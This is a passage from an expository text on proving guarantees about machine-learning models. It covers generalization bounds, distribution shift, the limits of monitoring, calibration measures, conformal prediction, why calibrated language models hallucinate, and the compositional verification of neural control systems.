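The more precise network performs better, but its guarantee from training data is much worse because it has about eight times as many bits to choose. Each network's test accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of its training accuracy, so almost all of the discount in the third column comes from the proof's bound being loose.

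MLCert's theorem makes no assumption about how training works. It treats TensorFlow as a procedure that might return any weights, so a bug in the gradient code could make the network worse but couldn't invalidate the bound. Certigrad's theorem, by contrast, covers only the gradients.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Bagnall and Stewart also took two standard inequalities about entropy and the properties of floating-point numbers as axioms, and they used an unverified program to count the correct predictions. They give two reasons to prove a bound from training data even though a test set gives a better one. Setting data aside leaves less for training, which is a problem when data are scarce, and a test set loses its value if people keep adjusting the model to score well on it.

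### Decision stumps and a gap in the textbooks

The goal in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a framework introduced by Leslie Valiant, is to find a learner and a sample size such that the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) gives a machine-checked proof in Lean for one of the simplest classes of models.

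A decision stump compares a number with a threshold. In one example, a patient has a disease exactly when the level of some protein is at or below an unknown threshold *t*. The learner estimates *t* as the highest level among the patients known to be ill. This estimate can never be above *t*, so the learner's only mistake is to classify patients as healthy when their levels are above the estimate but at or below *t*.

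Now take the interval just below *t* that contains a fraction ε of all patients. If at least one patient in the sample falls in it, the estimate also lies in it, and the error is at most ε. The chance that all *n* patients miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the same calculation as the inspector's, so about 300 patients are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 patients to limit the gap between true and measured error to 1% with the same confidence. Fewer are needed here because we assume that a threshold separates ill patients from healthy ones without exception.

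This proof resembles the one in standard textbooks, and it is flawed because an interval containing exactly a fraction ε may not exist. If half the patients have level 0, half have level 1, and *t* is 0.5, then every interval ending at *t* contains either half of the patients or none of them. Tassarotti and colleagues found that three textbooks either gave an incorrect proof of a closely related result or left out the hardest step. Choosing an interval that contains at least ε, but at most ε once its left endpoint is removed, fixes the proof. The theorem is true, and the books prove it correctly later by other means.

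### Bounds for infinite classes

Counting bits treats two networks with nearly identical weights as entirely different, though they make nearly identical predictions. *Rademacher complexity* measures a class of functions by how well its members can fit noise. Toss a coin for each example *x*ₖ to get a sign σₖ of +1 or −1, find the function whose outputs match the signs best, and average the result over all possible tosses:

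*R* = average over σ of the largest value of |(1/*n*) Σ σₖ *f*(*x*ₖ)| for any *f* in the class.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a sample average within

2*R* + *b*√(2 ln(1/δ)/*n*)

of its true average. Here *b* is a limit on the size of the functions' outputs, and *R* is averaged over samples as well as coin tosses.

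The worked examples are linear predictors. If the weight vector has length at most *W* and no input is longer than *X*, then *R* is at most *XW*/√*n*. With *X* = *W* = 1, 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, the margin is about 0.057, whether the predictor has ten weights or ten million. Counting the bits of ten million weights would give a useless margin, far greater than 1. But someone has to fix *W* before seeing the data, and a larger *W* gives a weaker guarantee.

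The theorem assumes independent draws, though its list of hypotheses doesn't mention independence. Sonoda and colleagues define the sample as a point in a product space, which makes the draws independent by construction. This simplifies proofs, but someone who audits the theorem by reading its hypotheses could miss its strongest assumption about the world.

A bound for an infinite class needs a probability for the event "some function in the class has a large gap", but when the class is uncountable, this event can be so irregular that it has no probability. Textbooks often ignore this problem. According to the usual theorem, a class only needs finite *VC dimension* for PAC learning to work. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class's members can label in every possible way. For stumps it is 1, because no stump can label the lower of two levels healthy and the higher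 ill. But *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of the same dimension and a learner that always fits its training data but fails to PAC learn the class. The usual theorem therefore also needs the class to be sufficiently regular. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proved in Lean that a weaker condition than one recently proposed is enough for the standard argument. The problem does not arise for a real program, which has finitely many parameter settings, but it shows that a false theorem can look correct on paper.

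The machine-checked theory has grown quickly. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, report about 30,000 lines of Lean, written with an AI agent under some 500 hours of human supervision. Their bounds depend only on functions close to the best one, not the whole class, which gives much sharper results for linear regression. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) also includes a machine-checked lower bound, a proof that no learner can do better than a certain rate. Nearly all these theorems still concern classes much simpler than the networks people deploy.

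### Bounds for large models

For large networks, most of the older bounds are *vacuous*, meaning that they allow an error rate of 100%. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) obtained useful bounds for judges, which are models that decide whether another model's responses are safe. Their bounds penalise some models more than others. Nobody has checked these proofs in a proof assistant.

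The method divides the allowed failure probability δ among the possible models before the data is seen, giving a share of about 2⁻ᵏ to a model that takes *k* bits to describe. Simpler models therefore get tighter bounds. The description only has to include adjustments made using the sample, so the 8 billion parameters of a judge that existed before the sample add nothing to *k*.

Lamb and colleagues kept those adjustments tiny. In one configuration, each of the model's 32 layers gets one adjustable number, rounded to two bits, for a total of 64 bits. Giving each layer its own 16-bit scale would bring the total to 576 bits, while sharing one scale across all the layers brings it to only 80. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.14 for 576 bits and about 0.06 for 80. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter inequality. Across five judges and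 four benchmarks, the shared scale gave the tightest bounds in every case. Lamb and colleagues also certify a measure that depends on the judges' stated probabilities.

The original model must not depend on the sample. This may be hard to confirm for a public benchmark, because its examples could have been in the original model's training data.

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use verification to get a generalization bound. A training procedure is *stable* if replacing one training example barely changes the model's loss on any other example. Stable training can't depend much on the particular sample, so its results should carry over to new data. To prove stability, they run training with intervals instead of numbers, much as a verifier passes intervals through a network. This gives a region containing every set of parameters that training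 could have produced with up to *k* examples replaced. They bound the loss throughout that region, then multiply by a correction for having seen only one sample. With their default settings and 95% confidence, the correction is a factor of about 3.9.

One version of the method also needs a validation set, and its theorem holds with probability 1 − δ − η, where η is the chance that the validation set is misleading. The two uncertainties add, as Adams's rule requires. The method worked for small classifiers trained on top of language models, but its intervals widen with every layer and training step. The method also bounds the average gap over all the training sets that could have been drawn, so the gap for the model actually trained could be larger.

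When there is plenty of data, an ordinary test set is still the better choice. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) acknowledges that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proves that a company correctly computed a number that tends to go with good generalization. It does not bound the gap between performance on training data and on unseen data, and it leaves the link between the number and generalization to be tested empirically.

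### Checking a model with less data than learning takes

A client who buys a model may want to know its error rate and whether it is nearly as good as the best model of its type. The client could find out by training the best model itself, but then it would have no reason to buy one. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues asked whether the client could check this with less data than training requires, by questioning a seller it doesn't trust. In *PAC verification*, the client should usually accept if the seller is honest, and should rarely accept a model much worse than the best, whatever a dishonest seller tells it.

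The difficult part is showing that nothing better exists. Consider again the blood test, which calls people ill if their protein level is below a threshold, but suppose that no threshold separates the ill from the healthy perfectly. The seller claims that 10% of all people are healthy with levels in a certain low range, and another 10% are ill with levels in a certain high range. A threshold below the high range misses all those ill people. Any other threshold is above the low range, so it calls all those healthy people ill. Every threshold is therefore wrong about at least 10% of people. If the seller's threshold is wrong about 15%, no other can beat it by more than five percentage points. The client only has to check those two percentages and the seller's error rate, which takes a modest number of fresh examples.

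Verification saves few examples with one threshold, but Goldwasser and colleagues also studied a class with *d* thresholds, each on its own segment of the line. Learning takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, while verification takes a number proportional to √*d*, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 segments, that means 10,000 examples for learning and 100 for verification, before constants. Verification guarantees only that the model's error is at most about twice the best possible, plus a small margin. For another class, however, they proved that verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. In every case, the client's examples must be independent draws from the distribution it cares about.

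### When deployment data differ

Suppose the test examples come from a distribution *D* and the deployed model faces another distribution, *Q*. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(*D*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so

|error(*f*, *Q*) − error(*f*, *D*)| ≤ TV(*D*, *Q*).

The error rate can change by the full distance between the two distributions. When the "no rain" program moves from the desert to the city, its error rate rises by 0.58, which is also the distance between the distributions if they cover only whether it rains.

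A complete argument about deployment has to add several margins to the test error. If a model gets 3% of 10,000 test examples wrong, sampling error can add up to 2 percentage points, and a distance of at most 0.1 between the test and deployment distributions can add another 10. The error rate in deployment is then at most 15%, but 10 of those 15 points come from the bound on the distance, which nobody has derived from the program.

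No proof about the code can establish how accurate the network will be on users' photographs, even when combined with the training data and the test results. The proof, data and results would be the same whether users later sent photographs like the test images or only the kind that the network gets wrong.

Bagnall and Stewart acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover changes in the distribution, tampering with the sampling, or poisoned training data. Lamb and colleagues require the model being judged, its system prompt and the mix of user requests to stay the same between certification and deployment. If a company rewrites its chatbot's system prompt, the judge's certificate may no longer apply, and the company has to compute a new one.

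The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If a new camera makes every photograph slightly brighter, it may never produce an image that the old camera could have produced. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate, even if the network works just as well as before.

### Weaker premises and monitoring

People can weaken the assumptions behind such a deduction or monitor whether they hold. A robustness proof allows a weaker assumption about the new camera. If the camera changes each pixel by at most 2/255 and never changes the correct label, the network's accuracy on the new photographs is at least its certified accuracy on the old ones. Engineers can test this assumption in a laboratory. The robustly trained CIFAR-10 network from the verification contest had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. If that figure came from 10,000 independent images, the network would get at least 64%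 of the new camera's images right, with 99.9% confidence.

The independence assumption can also be weakened by using the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which is in Lean's mathematics library and allows each example to depend on the ones before it. Each example has some probability that the model would get it wrong, given everything that had happened so far. With probability at least 0.999, the average of these probabilities over 10,000 examples is within 0.02 of the measured error rate, even if the examples are successive frames of a video or the data are drifting. This average describes only the examples that the model has already faced, so using it to predict the error rate on the next 10,000 requires the further premise that the future will resemble the past.

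Some guarantees require no assumption about how the data are distributed. Suppose there are 1,024 possible thresholds for the blood test, and the learner is told the right answer after each prediction. If it always predicts what most of the remaining thresholds imply, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the patients. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives the best possible limits for intervals and unions of intervals, with the exact formulas checked in Lean. These guarantees do require a strong assumption about the labels, which must follow one of the rules in the class without exception. They also don't limit when the mistakes happen, so the mistakes could come when they do the most harm.

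Monitoring works best when someone can collect correct labels after deployment, because then they can repeat the test. But each repetition weakens the overall guarantee. If each weekly check is reliable with probability 0.999, the probability that all the checks over a hundred weeks are reliable is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9. Rare errors are also hard to monitor, because showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million independent examples without a failure.

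Without labels, a monitor can only compare inputs, so it can miss a change in how inputs relate to labels. If a new variant of a disease makes people ill at higher protein levels, the readings might look the same as before while the old threshold misses patients. Even changes in the inputs can be hard to detect. A test that works for all distributions needs at least on the order of √*k* examples to tell whether two distributions over *k* possible inputs are identical or some fixed distance apart. An 8-by-8 image with only black and white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so √*k* is about 4 billion. Practical monitors instead check for particular kinds of change and can miss others.

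A monitor also detects a change only after it has begun. A week of bad predictions before detection may be acceptable for a spam filter, but it would not be for car brakes, which Bagnall and Stewart suggest verifying with proofs that use generalization bounds.

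## Calibration as a specification

An error rate makes sense only if a model commits to an answer, but many models output a probability instead. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it then rained. No single outcome can refute a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, so a specification for probabilities has to cover many forecasts at once.

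The usual specification is *calibration*. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster *p* is perfectly calibrated on a distribution *D* if, for every value *v* that it uses,

the probability that *y* = 1, given that *p*(*x*) = *v*, is *v*.

On the days when a calibrated program forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Like an error rate, calibration depends on the distribution as well as the program. A program that always forecasts a 2% chance of rain is calibrated in the desert from the earlier example, but not in the city where it rains on 60% of days.

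Calibration is useful because people can act on calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If the chance of rain is *q*, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − *q*) from carrying it and 0.9*q* from leaving it, so the person should carry it when *q* is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply the same rule to the forecast. Gopalan and Hu prove that, for every decision, no other rule based on the forecasts alone does better on average than treating them as the true probabilities. If a forecaster is not calibrated, there is some decision in which trusting the forecasts does worse than some other rule based on them.

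The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It is calculated by grouping cases with the same forecast, finding the gap between the forecast and the frequency of the event in each group, and averaging the gaps over all cases. Suppose a program forecasts 0.8 in 60% of cases, where the event happens 70% of the time, and 0.3 in the rest, where it happens 35% of the time. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

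### Calibrated and useless

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other forecasts 50% every day, yet both are perfectly calibrated. Anyone who knows an event's overall frequency can be calibrated by forecasting that frequency every time, so calibration is a weak specification, much like the sorting specification that accepted an empty list.

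This weakness can hurt people. Suppose half of a hospital's patients carry a gene that gives them a 90% chance of falling ill, and the others have a 10% chance. A program that forecasts 50% for everyone has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its forecast is off by 40 percentage points for every patient.

One remedy is to require accuracy as well. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², so lower is better, and forecasting the true probability minimises it on average. The score is the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is 0 for a calibrated forecaster. The second is the average of *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the frequency of the event among cases with the same forecast. At the hospital, forecasting 50% for everyone scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while forecasting 90% and 10% scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

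It is hard to know what Brier score to require. Gopalan and Hu point out that a bad score may mean either that the forecaster is poor or that the events are unpredictable. If the specification for the hospital's program required a score of 0.05 or lower, no program whose only input was the gene could meet it.

Another remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of a list of groups as well as overall. The 50% forecaster fails this requirement if the list includes carriers of the gene. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, proved that for any list of large groups there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. Someone still has to write the list, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups they leave out.

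Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalise this. Take a set of patients with their real outcomes, then make a copy in which a weighted coin decides each patient's outcome, using the program's forecast as the weight. The program meets the specification if no test in a chosen family can tell the real data from the copy, except with some small advantage ε. Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which give the tests increasing access:

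1. The tests see only the patients and outcomes.
2. They also see the forecast for each patient.
3. They can ask the program for forecasts about other patients.
4. They can read the program's code.

The second level is essentially multicalibration. At the first two levels, there is always a program that passes and isn't much larger than the tests, with its size growing in proportion to 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions, a program may have to be far larger to pass at the last two levels. They conclude that people who audit risk forecasts, such as those some American courts use, should be allowed to query the program instead of seeing only its past predictions.

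The definition also gives a sensible answer when the world is deterministic. Suppose half the patients are certain to fall ill and the others are certain not to, but no feasible calculation can tell them apart. Forecasting 50% for everyone is off by 50 percentage points for each patient, but it passes every feasible test, and it would be unreasonable to demand more. The hospital program is different because a genetic test would show that its forecasts are wrong.

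### Why the usual measure jumps

Suppose an event happens in one of two cases. Forecasting 0.5 for both gives an ECE of 0. Forecasting 0.501 for the case in which it happens and 0.499 for the other moves each forecast slightly towards the truth, but raises the ECE to 0.499. The two cases no longer share a forecast, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, and each is off by 0.499.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that this could easily happen with neural networks, which tend to give every input a different probability. In practice, people sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. In the example, an even number of equal bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates the two cases, so the measured error is nearly 0.5. With an odd number, both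 cases fall in the same bin and the measured error is 0. Błasiok and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

The proposed fix is the *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it is 0.001, because setting both forecasts to 0.5 calibrates them perfectly.

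Rounding can make a program's actual ECE very different from its proven ECE. Suppose someone proves that a program gives exactly 0.5 to a large group of people, half of whom fall ill, so its ECE is 0. After rounding, the running program might return 0.5 for some of them and 0.49999997 for others. If it returned 0.5 for exactly those who fall ill, the ECE would be almost 0.5. A bound on the distance from calibration is much less sensitive to rounding. If rounding moves each forecast by at most η, the distance increases by at most η, so engineers can add a proven limit on the rounding error to the bound.

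The distance is hard to measure, however. Suppose a program forecasts 0.49 for 100 patients and 0.51 for another 100, and half of each group fall ill. If one ill patient in the first group and one healthy patient in the second swap forecasts, 49 of the 100 patients at 0.49 and 51 of the 100 at 0.51 fall ill. The forecasts are then perfectly calibrated after an average change of only 0.0002. But if the program's inputs are identical for all patients within each group, changing one patient's forecast changes the whole group's. The nearest calibrated forecaster then gives everyone 0.5, at a distance of 0.01. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based only on forecasts and outcomes must leave roughly this much ambiguity, with one possible distance about the square of another.

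The problem is still hard when the inputs are examined as well. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, and that the number of examples needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

A practical substitute is the *smooth calibration error*. It is the largest average of *w*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*), where *w* is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than the forecast does. The ECE is the same quantity without the limit on how fast *w* can change. In the two-case example, an unrestricted weight can jump from −1 at 0.499 to 1 at 0.501, which gives 0.499. A smooth weight can change by only 0.002 between them, which gives about 0.0005. Błasiok and colleagues show that the smooth error approximates the distance as well as any measure that uses only forecasts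 and outcomes can.

A small distance from calibration doesn't always protect someone who trusts the forecasts. If the two forecasts are reversed, so that the event happens at 0.499 and doesn't happen at 0.501, the distance is still 0.001, but a person who bets at even odds on whichever outcome looks more likely loses every time. The ECE does reveal the problem, because it is 0.501. Rounding both forecasts to 0.5 would fix this example, but *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) proves that any procedure for adjusting forecasts at a distance ε from calibration can leave an ECE of at least √ε/8. A specification for forecasts that people will bet on should therefore probably limit the ECE of a program that outputs only a few distinct values.

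### What a sample can establish

Suppose a program uses only ten different forecasts, and someone collects 1,000 independent cases for each. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with 95% confidence, all ten observed frequencies are within about 0.055 of the true ones. To reduce that margin to 0.01, they would need about 30,000 cases for each forecast, or 300,000 in total.

Rare events need fewer cases for the same margin. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) uses an inequality that accounts for how much the outcomes vary. If the event happens in 1% of the 1,000 cases given a particular forecast, the margin is about 0.030 instead of 0.055. That is still three times the event's frequency, which makes forecasts of rare disasters hard to verify.

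These calculations don't work if the program can output any number between 0 and 1 and bins are used only to measure its calibration. A bin's average can look right because errors inside it cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that for any choice of bins, and any continuous forecaster that never gives two inputs the same forecast, there is a distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

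Collecting more data doesn't help unless someone makes an assumption about the distribution. The proof by Gupta and colleagues compares two worlds, in both of which no two people get the same forecast:

- In the first world, a fair coin decides each outcome. The true frequency at every forecast is therefore 0.5.
- To build the second world, draw a trillion people from the first and record their outcomes. Future cases are random picks from this list, with the recorded outcomes. Each forecast now belongs to one person, so the true frequency at that forecast is either 0 or 1.

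A sample of 10,000 people from the second world almost certainly contains nobody twice, so it looks just like a sample from the first. If a method's intervals must contain the true frequency in both worlds at 95% confidence, their average width in the first world is at least 0.45.

This rules out a guarantee for the most popular ways of *recalibrating* a model (adjusting its outputs using fresh data). Platt scaling and temperature scaling both pass the model's output through a smooth, steadily rising curve, so different outputs stay different. Gupta and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee good calibration on every distribution, even with unlimited data. At 95% confidence, none can guarantee an error below 0.225. These methods may still work well in practice because true frequencies usually change gradually as the forecast changes, but the sample alone can't confirm that assumption.

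The way out is for the program itself to use only a limited number of forecasts. In *histogram binning*, it sorts its original outputs into bins and replaces each one with the frequency of the event in that bin, measured on fresh data. Gupta and colleagues prove that this works on every distribution. The drawback is that it needs a number of examples proportional to *B*/ε², for *B* bins and an error of ε. Kumar and colleagues reduce this with a method in three steps, each using a different part of the data:

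1. Fit a smooth curve, as in Platt scaling.
2. Choose bins that contain equal numbers of the curve's outputs.
3. Replace each output with the average of the curve's outputs in its bin.

Outcomes are all 0 or 1, but the curve's outputs within a bin are close together, so estimating their average takes far fewer examples. The number of examples needed is now proportional to 1/ε² + *B*, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 bins and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, before constants. In experiments with 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as large on ImageNet. The method guarantees only that the result will be nearly as well calibrated as the best curve in the chosen family. If every curve in the family fits badly, the result can be badly calibrated too, but the program has only 100 possible forecasts,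 so anyone with enough data can measure its calibration error.

These guarantees still need independent draws from the distribution the program will face. Gupta and colleagues show how to correct for a change in the mix of inputs alone, by giving more weight to examples that have become more common. This requires knowing or estimating how much more common each has become.

### A forecaster that works in any weather

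A different type of guarantee makes no assumption about how the data arise. It can't hold for a program whose forecasts are predictable. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance could keep the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 0.5 or more, and make it rain otherwise. Each forecast would then be off by at least 0.5, and always in the same direction on days with the same forecast, so the errors would never cancel. Drivers do something similar when they avoid a road because a program has forecast a traffic jam there.

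In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can defeat this opponent by choosing its forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the program and everything that has happened so far, but not the result of today's coin toss. Hart (2022) gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Allow only *N* + 1 evenly spaced forecasts from 0 to 1, and fix the number of days. This makes a finite game, in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and the opponent wants a high one.
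2. Suppose the opponent had to reveal its strategy first, including the odds for any random choices. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
3. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, it makes no difference who commits first in such a game if both sides can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does equally well against every opponent.

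Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to reduce the calibration error to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for an error of 0.01. This is roughly what we would expect if each of about *N* forecasts needs *N*² days for its frequency to settle.

Such a theorem suits formal verification unusually well because its only assumption about the world is that the outcome doesn't depend on today's coin toss, which engineers can do a lot to ensure. The random number generator must be part of the trusted base, because an opponent who can predict its output can again choose the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

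The theorem is a success for forecasting, but it equally shows a weakness of calibration, because the program achieves it without using meteorology or observations of the sky. Foster and Hart remark that the result casts doubt on calibration as a test of forecasters. A customer who asked only for proof of long-run calibration could get it with forecasts no better than the average rainfall.

### The Bayesian's expectation

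Another theorem appears to guarantee calibration without any coin tosses. A coherent Bayesian is a forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather and revises them by the standard rules as days pass. The statistician Philip Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Slovaronline's dictionary entry *CALIBRATION PARADOX* credits the first discovery to Pratt, a Harvard statistician, in 1962.

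A forecaster's error on a given day is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for dry, minus the forecast probability of rain. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero each day, whatever has happened before. The errors on days with a 70% forecast are therefore like a gambler's gains from a long series of fair bets, and their average shrinks to zero. This means the forecaster assigns probability 1 to rain falling on 70% of those days in the long run.

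Yet these forecasts are predictable, so the opponent above could choose a sequence of weather on which they fail badly, and the forecaster has to give that sequence probability 0. The philosopher Gordon Belot objects that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, because the sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical in a topological sense. Roughly, after any finite stretch of weather, the weather could continue in a way that leaves the forecaster badly miscalibrated.

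"Typical" in Belot's sense doesn't mean likely, and a Bayesian can reply that some sequences deserve probability 0. That is a reasonable defence of Bayesian belief, but it doesn't help someone buying a forecasting program. Dawid's theorem assumes that the weather follows the forecaster's own initial probabilities, and the buyer has no reason to believe this.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability, and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with, say, 90% probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the method to verification engineers.

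Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's temperature, and someone has recorded its errors on 99 days not used to train it. If the 90th smallest error was 3 degrees, the method predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be within 3 degrees of the forecast. If tomorrow is like the other 99 days, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and so is at most 3 degrees. This holds however inaccurate the program is, though an inaccurate program will produce wide intervals.

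The phrase "like the other 99 days" assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the days wouldn't change the probability of the data. This is slightly weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since dealing an ace makes another ace less likely. Exchangeability is still far stronger than any assumption required for Foster and Vohra's forecaster. If the 99 days were all in summer and tomorrow is in winter, the days aren't exchangeable and the guarantee doesn't hold.

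*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the lost coverage is at most a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the errors would change if the new case swapped places with one of the old ones. Someone who expects gradual drift can give recent days more weight. But as with the earlier bound on deployment error, nobody can calculate these distances from the program.

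Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over easy and hard cases. The intervals could always be right on the 90% of days when the weather is calm and always wrong on stormy days. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how to get 90% coverage within each of several bins, such as calm and stormy days, by comparing each new case only with earlier cases from the same bin.

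For yes-or-no events, the method can be valid but uninformative. If rain is a fair coin toss every day, a 90% prediction set has to include both "rain" and "no rain" on at least 80% of days. A calibrated forecast of 50% is more useful because people can use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### What proof assistants have checked

There appears to be no published machine-checked theorem that a forecaster is calibrated, whether outcomes are drawn independently or chosen by an opponent. The nearest result is in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026), a paper on conformal prediction that has been partly checked in Lean. The paper lists which claims Lean's kernel accepts as they stand and which depend on further named hypotheses, so its assumptions about the data are easy to find.

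*FormalSLT*, a Lean library for statistical learning theory, contains several tools that a calibration theorem would use. One is a type of bound that stays valid however often someone checks the data, which would suit a team that monitors a forecaster every week. The library's description lists no calibration theorem and states that the library does not verify any machine learning system end to end.

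The gap is probably due more to a lack of attention than to great difficulty. The result about ten forecasts needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Formalizing Hart's proof would require the minimax theorem and take more work, but it would be valuable because the proof assumes little about the world.

### Language models and the cost of calibration

Language models are poorly calibrated on at least some obscure facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, reports that even the latest models at the time produced overconfident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Three answers are too few to measure calibration, and no single figure can measure it for a language model in general, because a model may be well calibrated on school examinations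 but badly calibrated on dissertations.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue that requiring a model to be calibrated can conflict with requiring it never to assert a falsehood. They use "calibrated" in a special sense for models that generate text. Such a model is calibrated if, when one groups statements by how likely the model is to produce them, each group appears as often in its output as in real text.

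Suppose that 20% of the statements in new text give the birthday of somebody whose birthday wasn't in the training data. A calibrated model must also produce statements that weren't in its training data about 20% of the time, but it can't infer those birthdays from that data. If every date looks equally plausible, about 364 in 365 of the dates it gives will be wrong, so nearly 20% of its statements will be false. *Innovation* (2026) restates the general result that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the *missing mass*, the probability that a new true statement is one that the training data didn't contain. This requires that unseen truths look no more plausible than unseen falsehoods, and that the falsehoods far outnumber the truths.

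The argument applies even if the training data contain no errors. It doesn't apply to facts that follow a pattern, such as sums, because a model can learn the pattern and work out cases it hasn't seen.

A model can avoid inventing birthdays by saying that it doesn't know them. It then gives unfamiliar birthdays less often than they appear in real text, so it is no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. They suggest that something like this already happens, since developers give models further training that reduces false statements and also makes the models less calibrated.

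The conflict disappears if calibration has its ordinary meaning. A model that gives each date a 1 in 365 chance of being the birthday is calibrated and hasn't asserted anything false. A specification that requires a language model to be calibrated has to state whether calibration applies to the confidence the model expresses or to how often it produces each kind of statement. In the second case, also banning falsehoods could make the specification impossible to satisfy.

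## Learned components inside larger systems

Even a network with a low error rate is sometimes wrong, which may be unacceptable if it steers a car. Engineers can instead work out how badly the network could behave before the car left the road, then prove that it never behaves that badly. They need a mathematical description of the car, the road and the wind to do this, but they don't need to know how often the network is right.

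### Joining two proofs

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural cyber-physical system as a network *N*, the ordinary software *S* that calls it, and the physical world *W* in which both operate. The goal is to prove that the whole system, *W*(*S*(*N*)), has a safety property Φ, such as staying on the road.

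No single tool handles all of this well. Proof assistants can be used to reason about distances and velocities over unlimited time, but even representing a large network in them is difficult. Network verifiers can handle much larger networks but do not model the road. Some automated tools analyze the network and its surroundings together, step by step, but rarely for more than a few hundred steps.

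The *compositional approach* is to find a property ψ that concerns only the network, and then prove two things:

1. The network *N* has property ψ.
2. For every function *f*, if *f* has property ψ, then *W*(*S*(*f*)) has property Φ.

Together these two statements imply that the real system is safe. A network verifier proves the first, and a proof assistant checks the second. The second statement doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so engineers who retrain the network only have to repeat the first proof.

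### A car in a crosswind

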